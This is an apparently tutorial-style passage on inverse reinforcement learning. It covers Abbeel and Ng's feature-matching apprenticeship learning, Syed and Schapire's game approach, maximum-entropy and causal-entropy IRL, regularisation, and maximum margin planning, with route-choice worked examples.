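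In round 3, the demonstrator's point (15, 1) lies inside the triangle formed by the three routes, so no weights can put it on one side and all the routes on the other. No single route matches this point, but taking each route a third of the time does.

### Mixing policies

A **mixed policy** picks one of several policies at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end. Its feature expectations are the average of those policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of picking each one. If one highway policy keeps left and another keeps right, choosing between them with equal probability before each trip gives equal time in the two lanes on average, and the car never weaves. The choice must be made only once per trip, because choosing again every tenth of a second would make the car weave constantly.

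By mixing the policies found so far, the learner can reach any point in their **convex hull**, the region enclosed by a band stretched around their points. When the algorithm stops, the demonstrator is within ε of this region. A final calculation finds the point in the region closest to the demonstrator and the share of runs each policy should get.

Abbeel and Ng also suggest a way to avoid mixing, in which a person examines the policies on the list and chooses an acceptable one. When the margin is at most ε, at least one policy on the list does nearly as well as the demonstrator under any set of weights, including the true weights, which nobody knows. With k features, the person needs to examine only k + 1 policies, because any point in the hull can be written as a mixture of at most that many. This works only if the person can recognise good behaviour, but it gives a single policy that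 behaves the same way on every run.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the procedure as a game in which one player imitates and the other tries to distinguish the imitation from the original with a linear test. The game ends with either a test that the imitator cannot pass or a mixture that no linear test can distinguish from the original.

### The projection version

Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler version that does not need a quadratic-programming solver. The **projection** method keeps a single blended point μ̄ instead of the whole list of policies. At each round it sets the weights to λ = μ̄ − μ_D, the direction from the demonstrator to the blend. The planner finds the optimal policy for those weights, with feature expectations μ_new, and the blend moves along the line towards it:

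μ̄ ← μ̄ + s(μ_new − μ̄), where s = (μ_new − μ̄) · (μ_D − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖²

This choice of s takes the blend to the point on the line closest to the demonstrator. The remaining distance serves as t.

In the town, this method chooses the same first two new routes. But adding River Road then reduces the distance only from 0.137 to 0.126, because the blend can only move straight towards River Road and cannot change the balance between High Street and the ring road. This method therefore needs more rounds, whereas the max-margin version has already finished.

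The blend gets closer every time because the demonstrator's averages are themselves available to some policy. The planner's new policy therefore costs no more than the demonstrator under the current weights, and its point lies at least as far in the demonstrator's direction as the demonstrator does. Moving towards it shortens the distance. With features between 0 and 1, each round multiplies the distance by at most √k / √(k + (1−γ)²ε²), as long as it is still above ε. From this, Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after at most n rounds, where:

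n = O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

They also bounded the number of demonstrations, m, which grows with the number of features because each one adds another chance of error. To come within ε of the demonstrator's performance with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

For 64 features, an average error of 0.1 per step and 95% confidence, this comes to about 100,000 demonstrations, and the proof allows about 260,000 rounds of planning. These are worst-case guarantees, and the experiments used far less of both. (An estimate from a small sample might also correspond to no possible policy, in which case the distance cannot reach zero. Abbeel and Ng's longer proof covers this by showing convergence to a small region around the estimate.)

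### The gridworld

The algorithm's first test was a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks of 16 by 16. Each block had its own feature, equal to 1 when the agent was inside it. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of moves failed and sent it in a random direction. About one block in ten had a positive reward, which was hidden from the learner. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy.

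When given the demonstrator's exact feature expectations, the two versions converged at similar speeds, with the projection method slightly faster. Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of recorded trajectories and compared the algorithm with three kinds of direct copying. The first repeated the demonstrator's action in any square where it had seen one and moved at random elsewhere. The second used the demonstrator's most common action in each block, and the third chose actions in proportion to how often the demonstrator took them in that block.

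The feature-based method approached the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the other methods needed. It needed even fewer when it was given which blocks had rewards, but not the size of the rewards. The two methods that copied the demonstrator block by block never reached the demonstrator's performance, because the best action can differ between squares of the same block.

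The comparison somewhat favoured the feature-based method. It had a complete model of the grid's dynamics, while the copying methods had no planner, and the one that copied square by square had to learn each of the 16,384 squares separately. The feature-based method's score was also that of the best policy on the list it returned, and finding that policy requires the true reward. Still, the experiment shows why someone with a good model of the dynamics and only a few demonstrations might prefer this method, which requires estimating only 64 averages.

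### Five ways to drive

The second experiment had no true reward. One author drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could use any lane or the grass verge on either side. Five of the learner's 15 features recorded which lane or verge the car was in, and the other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane.

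In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions above all and then preferred lanes further to the right. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible. In a third style, the driver kept to the right lane but left the road to avoid cars, and in a fourth, the driver stayed on the right verge but returned to the road to hit them. In the last, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 iterations and selected a policy by inspection. They judged that every selected policy reproduced its style.

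The table gives the share of time for six of the features in two of the styles.

| Feature | Nice: demonstrator | Nice: learner | Nasty: demonstrator | Nasty: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.133 |
| Left verge | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Left lane | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.105 |
| Middle lane | 0.203 | 0.229 | 0.467 | 0.320 |
| Right lane | 0.598 | 0.604 | 0.470 | 0.576 |
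| Right verge | 0.066 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

For the nice style, the learner's averages closely match the demonstrator's. The demonstrator spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane, and the learner spent 60.4%. For the nasty style, the learner spent only 32.0% of its time in the middle lane, compared with the demonstrator's 46.7%, and spent more time than the demonstrator in the other two lanes. The distance between learner and demonstrator over these six features is about 0.05 for the nice style and 0.19 for the nasty one.

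The larger gap probably did little harm. A driver who wants to hit cars goes wherever the cars are, and two minutes of traffic is a small sample. The weights behind the selected policy also give the middle and right lanes almost the same reward (0.049 and 0.058), so switching time between them hardly changes the total. Under those weights, the learner scores about 0.003 higher than the demonstrator on the listed features, mainly because it hit more cars. A close match would guarantee that the learner does about as well as the demonstrator under every possible weighting, while this result covers only one. The gap would have mattered if the demonstrator had cared about the middle lane.

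The other weights also make sense. For the nice style, collisions have the largest penalty and the right lane the largest reward. But Abbeel and Ng's theory guarantees nothing about any set of weights, and they could not score the policies on a true reward because none existed. Their evidence from this experiment is a resemblance they judged by eye and a set of averages for policies they had selected.

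### A learner that does better than the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, objected that matching a poor demonstrator stops the learner from doing better. They showed that the learner can outperform the demonstrator if someone knows the sign of each weight. For example, a person might not know how many minutes a crossing turn is worth, but could be confident that extra minutes and crossing turns are both bad.

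Syed and Schapire described the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy, which can be a mixture, and an opponent chooses the weights to make the learner look as bad as possible compared with the demonstrator. If every feature is something undesirable, the weights are never negative, and scaling them to add up to 1 only sets the unit of cost. The learner's guaranteed saving is then:

v = max over policies π of min over weights λ of λ · (μ_D − μ(π))

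This value is never below zero. It stays the same if the opponent has to choose first, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. The learner can then find the optimal policy for the chosen weights, and that policy's cost under those weights is no higher than the demonstrator's.

In the town, River Road takes a minute less than the demonstrator's average and has the same number of turns, so always taking it is at least as good as the demonstrator's behaviour for every allowed weighting. But an opponent can reduce the saving to zero by putting all the weight on turns. The learner's best choice is to take River Road on five days in six and the ring road on the sixth, which averages 14.83 minutes and 0.83 turns. This saves one sixth of a minute and one sixth of a turn, so the weighted saving is 1/6 whatever the weights. The opponent's best reply is to count each turn as 5 minutes, which makes River Road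 and the ring road tie.

To find such a policy in larger problems, Syed and Schapire used a method that Freund and Schapire had developed for games too large to write out. All the features start with equal weight. At each round, the planner finds the optimal policy for the current weights, and the algorithm reduces every weight, most sharply for the features on which that policy does best compared with the demonstrator. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds, and with enough rounds and demonstrations:

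C(π_learner) ≤ C(π_demonstrator) − v + ε

The number of rounds grows with log k, while Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k log k. In the earlier example with 64 features, the guarantee requires about 17,000 rounds instead of 260,000, and about 14,000 demonstrations instead of 100,000. Syed and Schapire believed that their better analysis of the demonstrations would also apply to the projection method, so only the reduction in rounds comes from the new algorithm.

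The comparison used a driving simulator whose three features were collisions, leaving the road and speed. One demonstrator drove fast and was indifferent to collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection learner | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
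| Game learner | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection learner | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game learner | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game learner without a demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The game learner could not avoid all collisions when it learned from the fast driver, because if it had slowed down, an opponent could have scored it on speed alone and ranked it below the demonstrator. The bad driver imposed no such constraint, and the learner got the same results as it did with no demonstrator, because it was relying on the information the researchers had given it about good driving.

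This is an advantage only if the signs are right. Someone who takes the ring road because they enjoy a long drive would be worse off with the learner's shorter trips. When the sign of a feature is uncertain, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. The learner then must not exceed the demonstrator's average on either, so it has to match both. If every feature has a negative, v is zero and the learner only imitates the demonstrator.

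Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, describe the two approaches with one formula. Both look for the policy with the smallest worst-case excess cost:

excess(π) = max over allowed λ of λ · (μ(π) − μ_D)

If λ can be any vector of length at most 1, the excess equals the distance between the two feature expectations, so the best possible policy matches the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly. If the weights in λ must instead be non-negative and sum to 1, the excess is the largest amount by which the learner exceeds the demonstrator on any single feature. This can be negative, so the learner can do better than an exact match.

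According to Ho and colleagues, Syed and others removed the repeated planning in 2008. Their method treats the frequency of each action in each state as an unknown and constrains these frequencies to values that some policy could produce. Feature expectations are linear in these frequencies, so a single linear program can find the policy. Abbeel and Ng had suggested this direction in 2004, but noted that exact solutions would be feasible only for small problems.

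### Which match?

These methods find a policy with suitable feature averages, but usually many policies have them, as in the earlier example of Quarry Lane on the moor. If the town opened a fourth route that took 15 minutes and had one crossing turn, a learner could match the demonstrator by always taking it, by dividing its trips equally among the three older routes, or by any mixture of the two. The match that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns depends on its starting policy and planner, although the matches give very different predictions of where the driver will be tomorrow.

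Matching also leaves the cost function ambiguous. In the town, the max-margin algorithm's last weights made a turn worth 3.5 minutes. A planner with those weights always takes River Road and averages (14, 1), which doesn't match the demonstrated average. High Street is optimal only if a turn is worth at most 2 minutes, and the ring road only if it is worth at least 5, so no weights except zero make a mixture that includes both optimal. Someone who wanted a cost function for another town would have a list of policies for this one but no single set of nonzero weights that makes them all optimal. Ziebart and colleagues addressed both ambiguities in 2008 with the maximum-entropy model, which uses one cost function to give every route a probability.

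## Why does cost learning stop when the features match?

Ziebart and colleagues kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the feature averages match, and chose the matching distribution over trajectories with the highest **entropy**, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. This choice leads to a cost function, and fitting that function to the demonstrations by standard statistical methods stops exactly when the averages match.

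Suppose three routes lead to a hospital. They have 0, 1 and 2 unguarded turns (turns across traffic with no signal) and are otherwise alike, so the only feature is the number of unguarded turns. Over many trips, the demonstrator averages 0.5. (The earlier town is less useful here, because its only match splits the trips equally and the weights that produce it are zero.)

### The least committed match

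The entropy of a distribution p over trajectories is:

H(p) = −∑ p(τ) log p(τ)

It is zero when one route is certain, and with three routes it is highest, at 1.10, when all are equally likely. Many distributions over the hospital routes average 0.5 turns, including these four:

| Share of trips with 0, 1 and 2 turns | Average turns | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.562 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
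| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.898 |
| 0.616, 0.268, 0.116 | 0.5 | 0.901 |

The top row gives the one-turn route zero probability, although the average is no evidence that the driver avoids it. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only certain averages should choose the highest-entropy distribution that matches them, because any other choice adds an assumption. Ziebart and colleagues applied this principle to paths.

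The standard way to maximise a function under constraints is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. Let φ(τ) be the feature totals along trajectory τ, and μ̂ the demonstrator's averages. The constraints are that the average of φ equals μ̂ and that the probabilities sum to 1, so the function to maximise is:

L = −∑ p(τ) log p(τ) − λ · (∑ p(τ)φ(τ) − μ̂) − ν(∑ p(τ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

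−log p(τ) − 1 − λ · φ(τ) − ν = 0

Solving for p(τ), and choosing ν so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives:

p(τ) = exp(−λ · φ(τ)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = ∑ exp(−λ · φ(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′

The multipliers λ, introduced as penalties for missing the averages, become the weights of a cost function. Trajectories with equal cost have equal probability, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.72.

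The size of the weights now matters as well as their ratio, because larger weights describe a more consistent driver. For the driver in the earlier town who uses River Road eight days in ten and each of the other roads one day in ten, the maximum-entropy weights are 1.39 per minute and 4.85 per crossing turn, so a turn counts as much as 3.5 minutes. Doubling both weights would leave that trade-off unchanged, but the model's probability of River Road would rise to 97%.

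### The cost that makes the demonstrations most probable

The same weights come from a different starting point. Assume that trajectories follow the exponential formula, and look for the λ that makes the m recorded trajectories most probable. This is **maximum likelihood**, the usual way to fit a statistical model. The average log probability of the recordings is:

ℓ(λ) = (1/m) ∑ log p(τᵢ) = −λ · μ̂ − log Z(λ)

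The recordings affect this formula only through their feature averages. So two drivers in the same place with the same feature averages produce the same learned cost, even if they never use the same road.

To connect the two problems, substitute the exponential solution back into L. Its entropy is λ · E_p[φ] + log Z(λ), where E_p is the average under the model, and the terms containing E_p[φ] cancel:

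g(λ) = λ · μ̂ + log Z(λ) = −ℓ(λ)

Minimising g over λ is the **dual** of the maximum-entropy problem, meaning the same problem restated in terms of its multipliers. Since g = −ℓ, minimising g also maximises the likelihood.

The gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights. Differentiating log Z gives:

∇ log Z(λ) = (1/Z(λ)) ∑ −φ(τ) exp(−λ · φ(τ)) = −E_p[φ]

∇ℓ(λ) = E_p[φ] − μ̂

So the gradient is the **residual**, the model's feature expectation minus the demonstrator's. The simplest learning rule takes repeated steps of size η along it:

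λ ← λ + η(E_p[φ] − μ̂)

This rule raises the cost of an unguarded turn if the model makes more of them on average than the demonstrator, and lowers it if the model makes fewer. The weights stop changing exactly when the averages are equal, so feature matches are the rule's only **fixed points**.

The signs are easy to confuse. With rewards, as in Ziebart and colleagues' main paper, the gradient is the demonstrator's average minus the model's. In their short abstract on the same work, they use costs but print the difference in the same order. With costs, that difference is the gradient of g, so a program that followed it to increase the likelihood would move away from the match.

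Every point where the gradient of g is zero is a global minimum, because g is convex. Its second derivatives form the covariance matrix of the features under the model, so g never curves downward in any direction. More than one set of weights may reach the minimum. If every route had the same number of road segments, for instance, any weight on segments would give the same probabilities. Manning notes in lecture slides on maximum-entropy models that the best distribution is always unique, even when its parameters are not.

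### The calculation for three routes

For the hospital routes, Z(λ) = 1 + e^(−λ) + e^(−2λ), and the model's average number of turns is (e^(−λ) + 2e^(−2λ)) / Z(λ). Starting from λ = 0 with a step size of 1, learning proceeds as follows:

| Step | λ | Probability of 0, 1 and 2 turns | Model's average | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.680 | 0.180 |
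| 2 | 0.68 | 0.567, 0.287, 0.146 | 0.579 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.592, 0.278, 0.130 | 0.538 | 0.038 |
| Limit | 0.834 | 0.616, 0.268, 0.116 | 0.500 | 0 |

Each residual is also the next change in λ. Setting the average to 0.5 gives an exact equation for the limit of λ. With x = e^(−λ), the equation is 3x² + x − 1 = 0, so x ≈ 0.434 and λ ≈ 0.834.

Near the limit, each step removes about 48% of the remaining error, because the variance of the number of turns is 0.48 there. With a step size above about 4.1, each step would overshoot by more than the last, and the learning would never converge. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that* also warns that the cost updates need careful control.

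The feature averages match over the whole distribution of routes. A planner that always returned the lowest-cost route would average 0 turns, because that route has none.

### Guarding against the worst case

The argument for maximum entropy so far is that it avoids unsupported assumptions, which is rather vague. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, present a more concrete argument that dates back at least to Topsøe's 1979 work.

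A forecaster must give a probability q for each route the driver could take tomorrow, knowing only that the driver averages 0.5 unguarded turns. The forecaster's loss is −log q for the route the driver takes. A forecast of (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the routes with 0, 1 and 2 turns risks an infinite loss, because the driver may take the two-turn route. A forecast of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) loses 0.857 on average if the driver divides trips equally between the first two routes, but 0.959 if the driver takes the no-turn route three times in four and the two-turn route otherwise.

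The maximum-entropy forecast has an average loss of 0.901 in both cases. Its loss on a route is λφ + log Z, so its average loss depends only on the average of φ, which is the same for every driver the forecaster considers possible. No other forecast has a lower worst-case average loss, because one of the possible drivers follows the maximum-entropy distribution itself, and any other forecast loses more than 0.901 on average against that driver.

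Grünwald and Dawid stay neutral on whether this justifies maximum entropy. They point out that planning for the worst case has its own problems, and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. The guarantee also depends on log loss. A traffic manager who cares only whether the route forecast as most likely is correct would have a different loss, and the best forecast might be different too.

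### Averages over long journeys

The learner must recompute the model's average feature values after every change to the weights. It can do this by listing every route when there are only three, but a journey with three choices at each of 20 junctions has about 3.5 billion routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them all by working backwards from the destination, as planning algorithms do.

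An ordinary planner computes the lowest cost from each state to the goal by taking a minimum over the actions at each step. This is value iteration. The maximum-entropy version replaces the minimum with a **soft minimum**:

softmin(q₁, q₂, …) = −log( e^(−q₁) + e^(−q₂) + … )

When every action has a certain result, one round of learning has these steps:

1. Set V = 0 at the destination.
2. Working backwards, compute Q(s, a) = λ · φ(s, a) + V(s′) for each action, where s′ is the next state, and then V(s) as the soft minimum of Q(s, a) over the actions.
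3. Give each action the probability π(a | s) = exp(V(s) − Q(s, a)).
4. Working forwards from the start, use these probabilities to find how often the model visits each state.
5. Multiply the frequency of each state and action by its features and add up the results to get E_p[φ].
6. Subtract μ̂ and change λ by a step in that direction.

Suppose the first junction on the way to the hospital leads to either a bypass with no unguarded turns or a road into the centre. A second junction, in the centre, leads to the routes with one and two unguarded turns. At λ = 0.834, those routes have costs of 0.834 and 1.668, and their soft minimum is 0.473. This is lower than either cost because having a choice of routes counts in favour of the centre. At the first junction, the bypass has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.473)) = 0.616. The remaining 0.384 splits into 0.268 and 0.116 at the second junction. These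 probabilities are the same as before, but calculating them this way doesn't require a list of complete routes.

Some other models at the time based the probability of each action on the cost of the best route after it, which is an ordinary minimum. If all three routes have the same cost, such a model gives the bypass a probability of 50% and each central route 25%. Ziebart and colleagues argued that equally good routes should be equally likely, and that the probabilities should not change on the return trip merely because the junctions come in a different order. Their model gives each route a probability of one third.

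The soft minimum also has a weakness, because the learned weights depend partly on which paths count as separate options. If the map split the one-turn route into ten nearly identical variants, the same weights would assign 79% of trips to those variants, although a driver might hardly notice the difference between them.

The calculation must also be accurate, because learning stops when the computed residual is zero, even if the true residual is not. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published versions of the 2008 algorithm compute the averages only approximately, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. They gave an exact method that handles demonstrations of different lengths. It pads the shorter ones with a dummy state, which keeps its running time proportional to the length of the longest. In their experiments, exact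 averages led to better learned rewards than approximate ones.

When a problem has too many states to list in a table, the learner can estimate the model's average features from sampled trajectories. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this to infer the goals of payment fraudsters, alternating between reward and policy updates.

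### When actions have uncertain results

The derivation so far lets the distribution p assign any probability to any trajectory. This is harmless on a road map, where the dynamics are nearly deterministic, but not when chance strongly affects the trajectory.

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues dealt with random dynamics by multiplying exp(−λ · φ(τ)) by the probabilities of the transitions along the trajectory. They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show how the approximation can fail, using an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. In a version with costs, a safe road costs 3, and a shortcut crosses a drawbridge that is down half the time. Taking the shortcut costs 1 if the bridge is down and 100 if it is up.

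| Trajectory | Chance factor × e^(−cost) | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe road | 1 × 0.0498 | 0.21 |
| Shortcut, bridge down | 0.5 × 0.3679 | 0.79 |
| Shortcut, bridge up | 0.5 × e^(−100) | almost 0 |

No driver can cross a lowered bridge on 79% of trips when it is down only half the time. Under the formula, though, the driver can choose the lucky outcome of a one-in-two chance for an added cost of log 2, or 0.69. A driver who followed the model's action probabilities would take the shortcut on 79% of trips, at an average cost of 50.5 each.

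Snoswell and colleagues later rigorously derived the 2008 formula as the distribution closest to the dynamics among those that match the features. The derivation explains what the formula optimises, but it doesn't mean a driver can achieve that distribution.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved the problem by changing which entropy the learner maximises. The entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts, one from the driver's choices and one from chance:

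H(trajectory) = H(actions, each given the state at that time) + H(next states, each given the last state and action)

Maximising the sum favours actions with unpredictable results. **Causal entropy** is the part from the actions alone:

H_causal = E[ −∑ₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

"Causal" means that each action can depend on what has already happened but not on future states, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains. If the dynamics are deterministic, the part that comes from chance is zero and the two methods are the same.

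In the algorithm, only step 2 changes. The cost of an action now includes an ordinary average over the possible next states:

Q(s, a) = λ · φ(s, a) + ∑ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The soft minimum still applies to the choice of action, because the driver makes that choice. The shortcut now has an expected cost of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5, compared with 3 for the safe road, so the driver in the model almost always takes the safe road.

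The gradient is still the residual, so learning stops at a match here as well. Gleave and Toyer note that the causal problem, written in terms of the policy, is not convex in general. But g is still convex in λ, and a soft policy that matches the features has the highest causal entropy of any matching policy. This is because, at any λ, the soft policy maximises causal entropy minus λ times the residual, which is just causal entropy for every policy that matches.

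Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey compared the causal model with one that uses the older treatment of chance. Three simulated agents chased and avoided one another on a four-by-four grid, where their moves sometimes failed. Each model learned from five trajectories of 40 steps and predicted the actions in another. The causal model consistently predicted better across six versions of the game.

Another test of the method used a simulated helicopter. The five demonstrations came from an optimal hovering controller with noise added to its actions. A margin-based method did poorly because no cost function had an optimal trajectory that matched the demonstrated feature averages. The causal model can match imperfect demonstrations because it produces a distribution of behaviour. The controller that was optimal for the model's learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and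 often better. The paper attributes the guarantee of doing at least as well to the quadratic form of the cost, so it may not hold for other kinds of cost.

Economists use a very similar model, called dynamic discrete choice, to infer people's preferences from a series of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of both fields, describes the two as nearly equivalent under economists' usual assumptions about random influences on each choice.

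### When no finite weights match

The gradient reaches zero only if some λ produces the demonstrator's averages, and sometimes none does. If the demonstrator always takes a hospital route with no unguarded turns, μ̂ is 0. The model gives the other routes some probability at every finite λ, so its average is always above 0 and λ keeps rising. With a step size of 1, λ is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million.

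With several features, the weights also grow without limit whenever the demonstrator's averages lie on the edge of the region that mixtures of trajectories can reach. In the earlier town example, a driver who alternates between High Street and River Road averages 13 minutes and 1.5 crossing turns. That point lies on one side of the triangle formed by the three routes. To match it, the model must give the ring road zero probability and the other two routes equal probability. The weight on a turn therefore stays at twice the weight on a minute while both grow without limit. The weight on collisions also grows without limit when a careful driver has no recorded collisions.

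*Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (Eck and Geyer, 2018) shows that the predictions are still usable. When a fitting program stops, its weights are infinitely far from the solution, but its probabilities are close to their limit. At λ = 6.9, for example, the model gives the route with no turns a probability of 99.9%. But the limit can be overconfident. Eck and Geyer fit a model to eight yes-or-no outcomes that were all "no" below a certain value and all "yes" above it. The fitted distribution gave zero probability to any other data, even though their confidence intervals were very wide. They warn that most statistical software checks for this problem badly or not at all.

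With random dynamics, the recorded averages can even fall outside the reachable region. If the drawbridge happened to be down on all three recorded mornings, no policy could match the recorded average, so the residual could never reach zero. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey avoid this by calculating the demonstrator's averages from its policy and the known dynamics, but they must first estimate the policy.

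The usual remedy is **regularisation**, which adds a penalty for large weights. With a squared penalty of strength β, the learner minimises:

g(λ) + (β/2)‖λ‖²

The gradient is now μ̂ − E_p[φ] + βλ, and setting it to zero gives:

E_p[φ] − μ̂ = βλ

The weights are now finite and unique, but the match is no longer exact. The features with the largest weights have the largest residuals.

| Demonstrator's average | Penalty β | λ | Model's average | Residual |
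|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | Infinite | 0 in the limit | 0 in the limit |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Another common penalty is α times the sum of the absolute weights. Any feature with a nonzero weight then has a residual of magnitude exactly α, and a feature gets zero weight if its residual would stay below α without one. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that adding this penalty is equivalent to solving the original maximum-entropy problem with each feature average allowed to differ from the demonstrated one by up to α.

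An exact match to the recordings may not be desirable. As *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation* observes, sample averages almost never equal the true ones, so even the true distribution would fail an exact test. If the demonstrator followed the fitted model and recorded 25 trips to the hospital, the standard error of the average would be 0.14 turns. The residual of 0.07 in the table is half that. The residual of 0.18 is more worrying because it means the model makes unguarded turns on some trips, whereas the demonstrator made none.

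### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method in 2008 on their Pittsburgh taxi records, which covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They believed this was the largest inverse reinforcement learning problem at the time by amount of demonstration data. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403.

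Each model received the start and end of a trip and predicted the route. One baseline predicted the fastest route, based on road speeds. Another, maximum margin planning, looked for weights under which the demonstrated route scores clearly better than the alternatives. A third used the action-by-action probabilities described above, and the researchers also ran an ordinary planner on the costs it had learned.

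| Model | Distance shared with the true route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action by action | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Planner on action-model costs | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model did best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements are significant at the 1% level. But most of its gain over the fastest-route baseline came from learning a cost at all. Measured by distance, its routes overlapped with the true routes by 6.4 percentage points more than the baseline's did, and by only about one point more than those of the best other learned model.

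The log probabilities differ more. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model gave a typical route 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did. The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures are for the training trips or the test trips. For speed, the researchers trained the maximum-entropy model on a limited set of reasonably good paths. If they used the same set to calculate the probabilities, that would have raised the model's score, because none of the probability would have gone to poor routes.

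The experiment did not test feature matching itself. The paper does not report the residuals, and the training method acted like an absolute-value penalty, so the match was probably approximate.

Because the model gives probabilities, it can also estimate where a driver is going from the first part of a trip. Suppose the driver has travelled from A to B. For each possible destination, let V(A) and V(B) be the soft-minimum costs of reaching it from those two points. Bayes' theorem then gives:

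P(destination | path so far) ∝ P(destination) · exp(V(A) − V(B))

If the trip so far has reduced the cost of reaching the station by 3 and the cost of reaching the airport by 1, the station becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the airport, assuming they were equally likely at the start.

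## Do margin-based, adversarial and neural-network methods also end in a match?

Maximum-entropy learning changes the weights by the residual, so it stops when the feature averages match. Most other methods of learning a cost function also stop when two averages agree, but these are not always averages of the original features, and the learner that achieves the match may not be the one later used for planning.

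### Comparing each demonstration with one plan

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich wanted to set the costs for an off-road robot whose planner returns only the cheapest path. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, therefore look for weights that make each demonstrated path cheaper than every alternative by a margin. The margin grows with a loss Lᵢ(τ), which measures how much path τ differs from demonstration τᵢ, for example by counting the map cells on τ that the demonstrator did not visit. In terms of costs, the simplest version of their method minimises:

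J(λ) = (1/n) ∑ᵢ [ λ · φ(τᵢ) − min over τ of ( λ · φ(τ) − Lᵢ(τ) ) ] + (β/2)‖λ‖²

The square bracket is zero if the demonstration's cost is lower than every other path's by the full margin, and positive otherwise. Subtracting the loss lowers the cost of wrong paths during training, so weights that still give the demonstration the lowest cost should also do so without the subtraction.

J has a kink wherever two paths tie for the minimum, so it has no unique gradient there. The learner uses a **subgradient** instead, which is the slope of any line (or plane, with several weights) that touches J at that point and never rises above it. To find one, it runs the planner on the loss-adjusted costs, takes the resulting path τᵢ*, and computes:

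g = (1/n) ∑ᵢ [ φ(τᵢ) − φ(τᵢ*) ] + βλ

λ ← λ − ηg

Without the penalty β, this is the maximum-entropy rule, except that it uses the features of one plan per demonstration instead of the model's average. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) makes the same comparison for road routes, with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm as the planner. The weights stop changing when the plans' average features exceed the demonstrations' by βλ, the same condition as in the maximum-entropy method with a squared penalty.

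However, only the loss-adjusted plans match, and the robot will plan without that adjustment. In their experiments, Ratliff and colleagues also squared the bracket. Squaring multiplies each demonstration's feature difference by the size of its bracket, so the demonstrations that the cost fits worst get the most weight, and the unweighted feature averages need not match when training ends.

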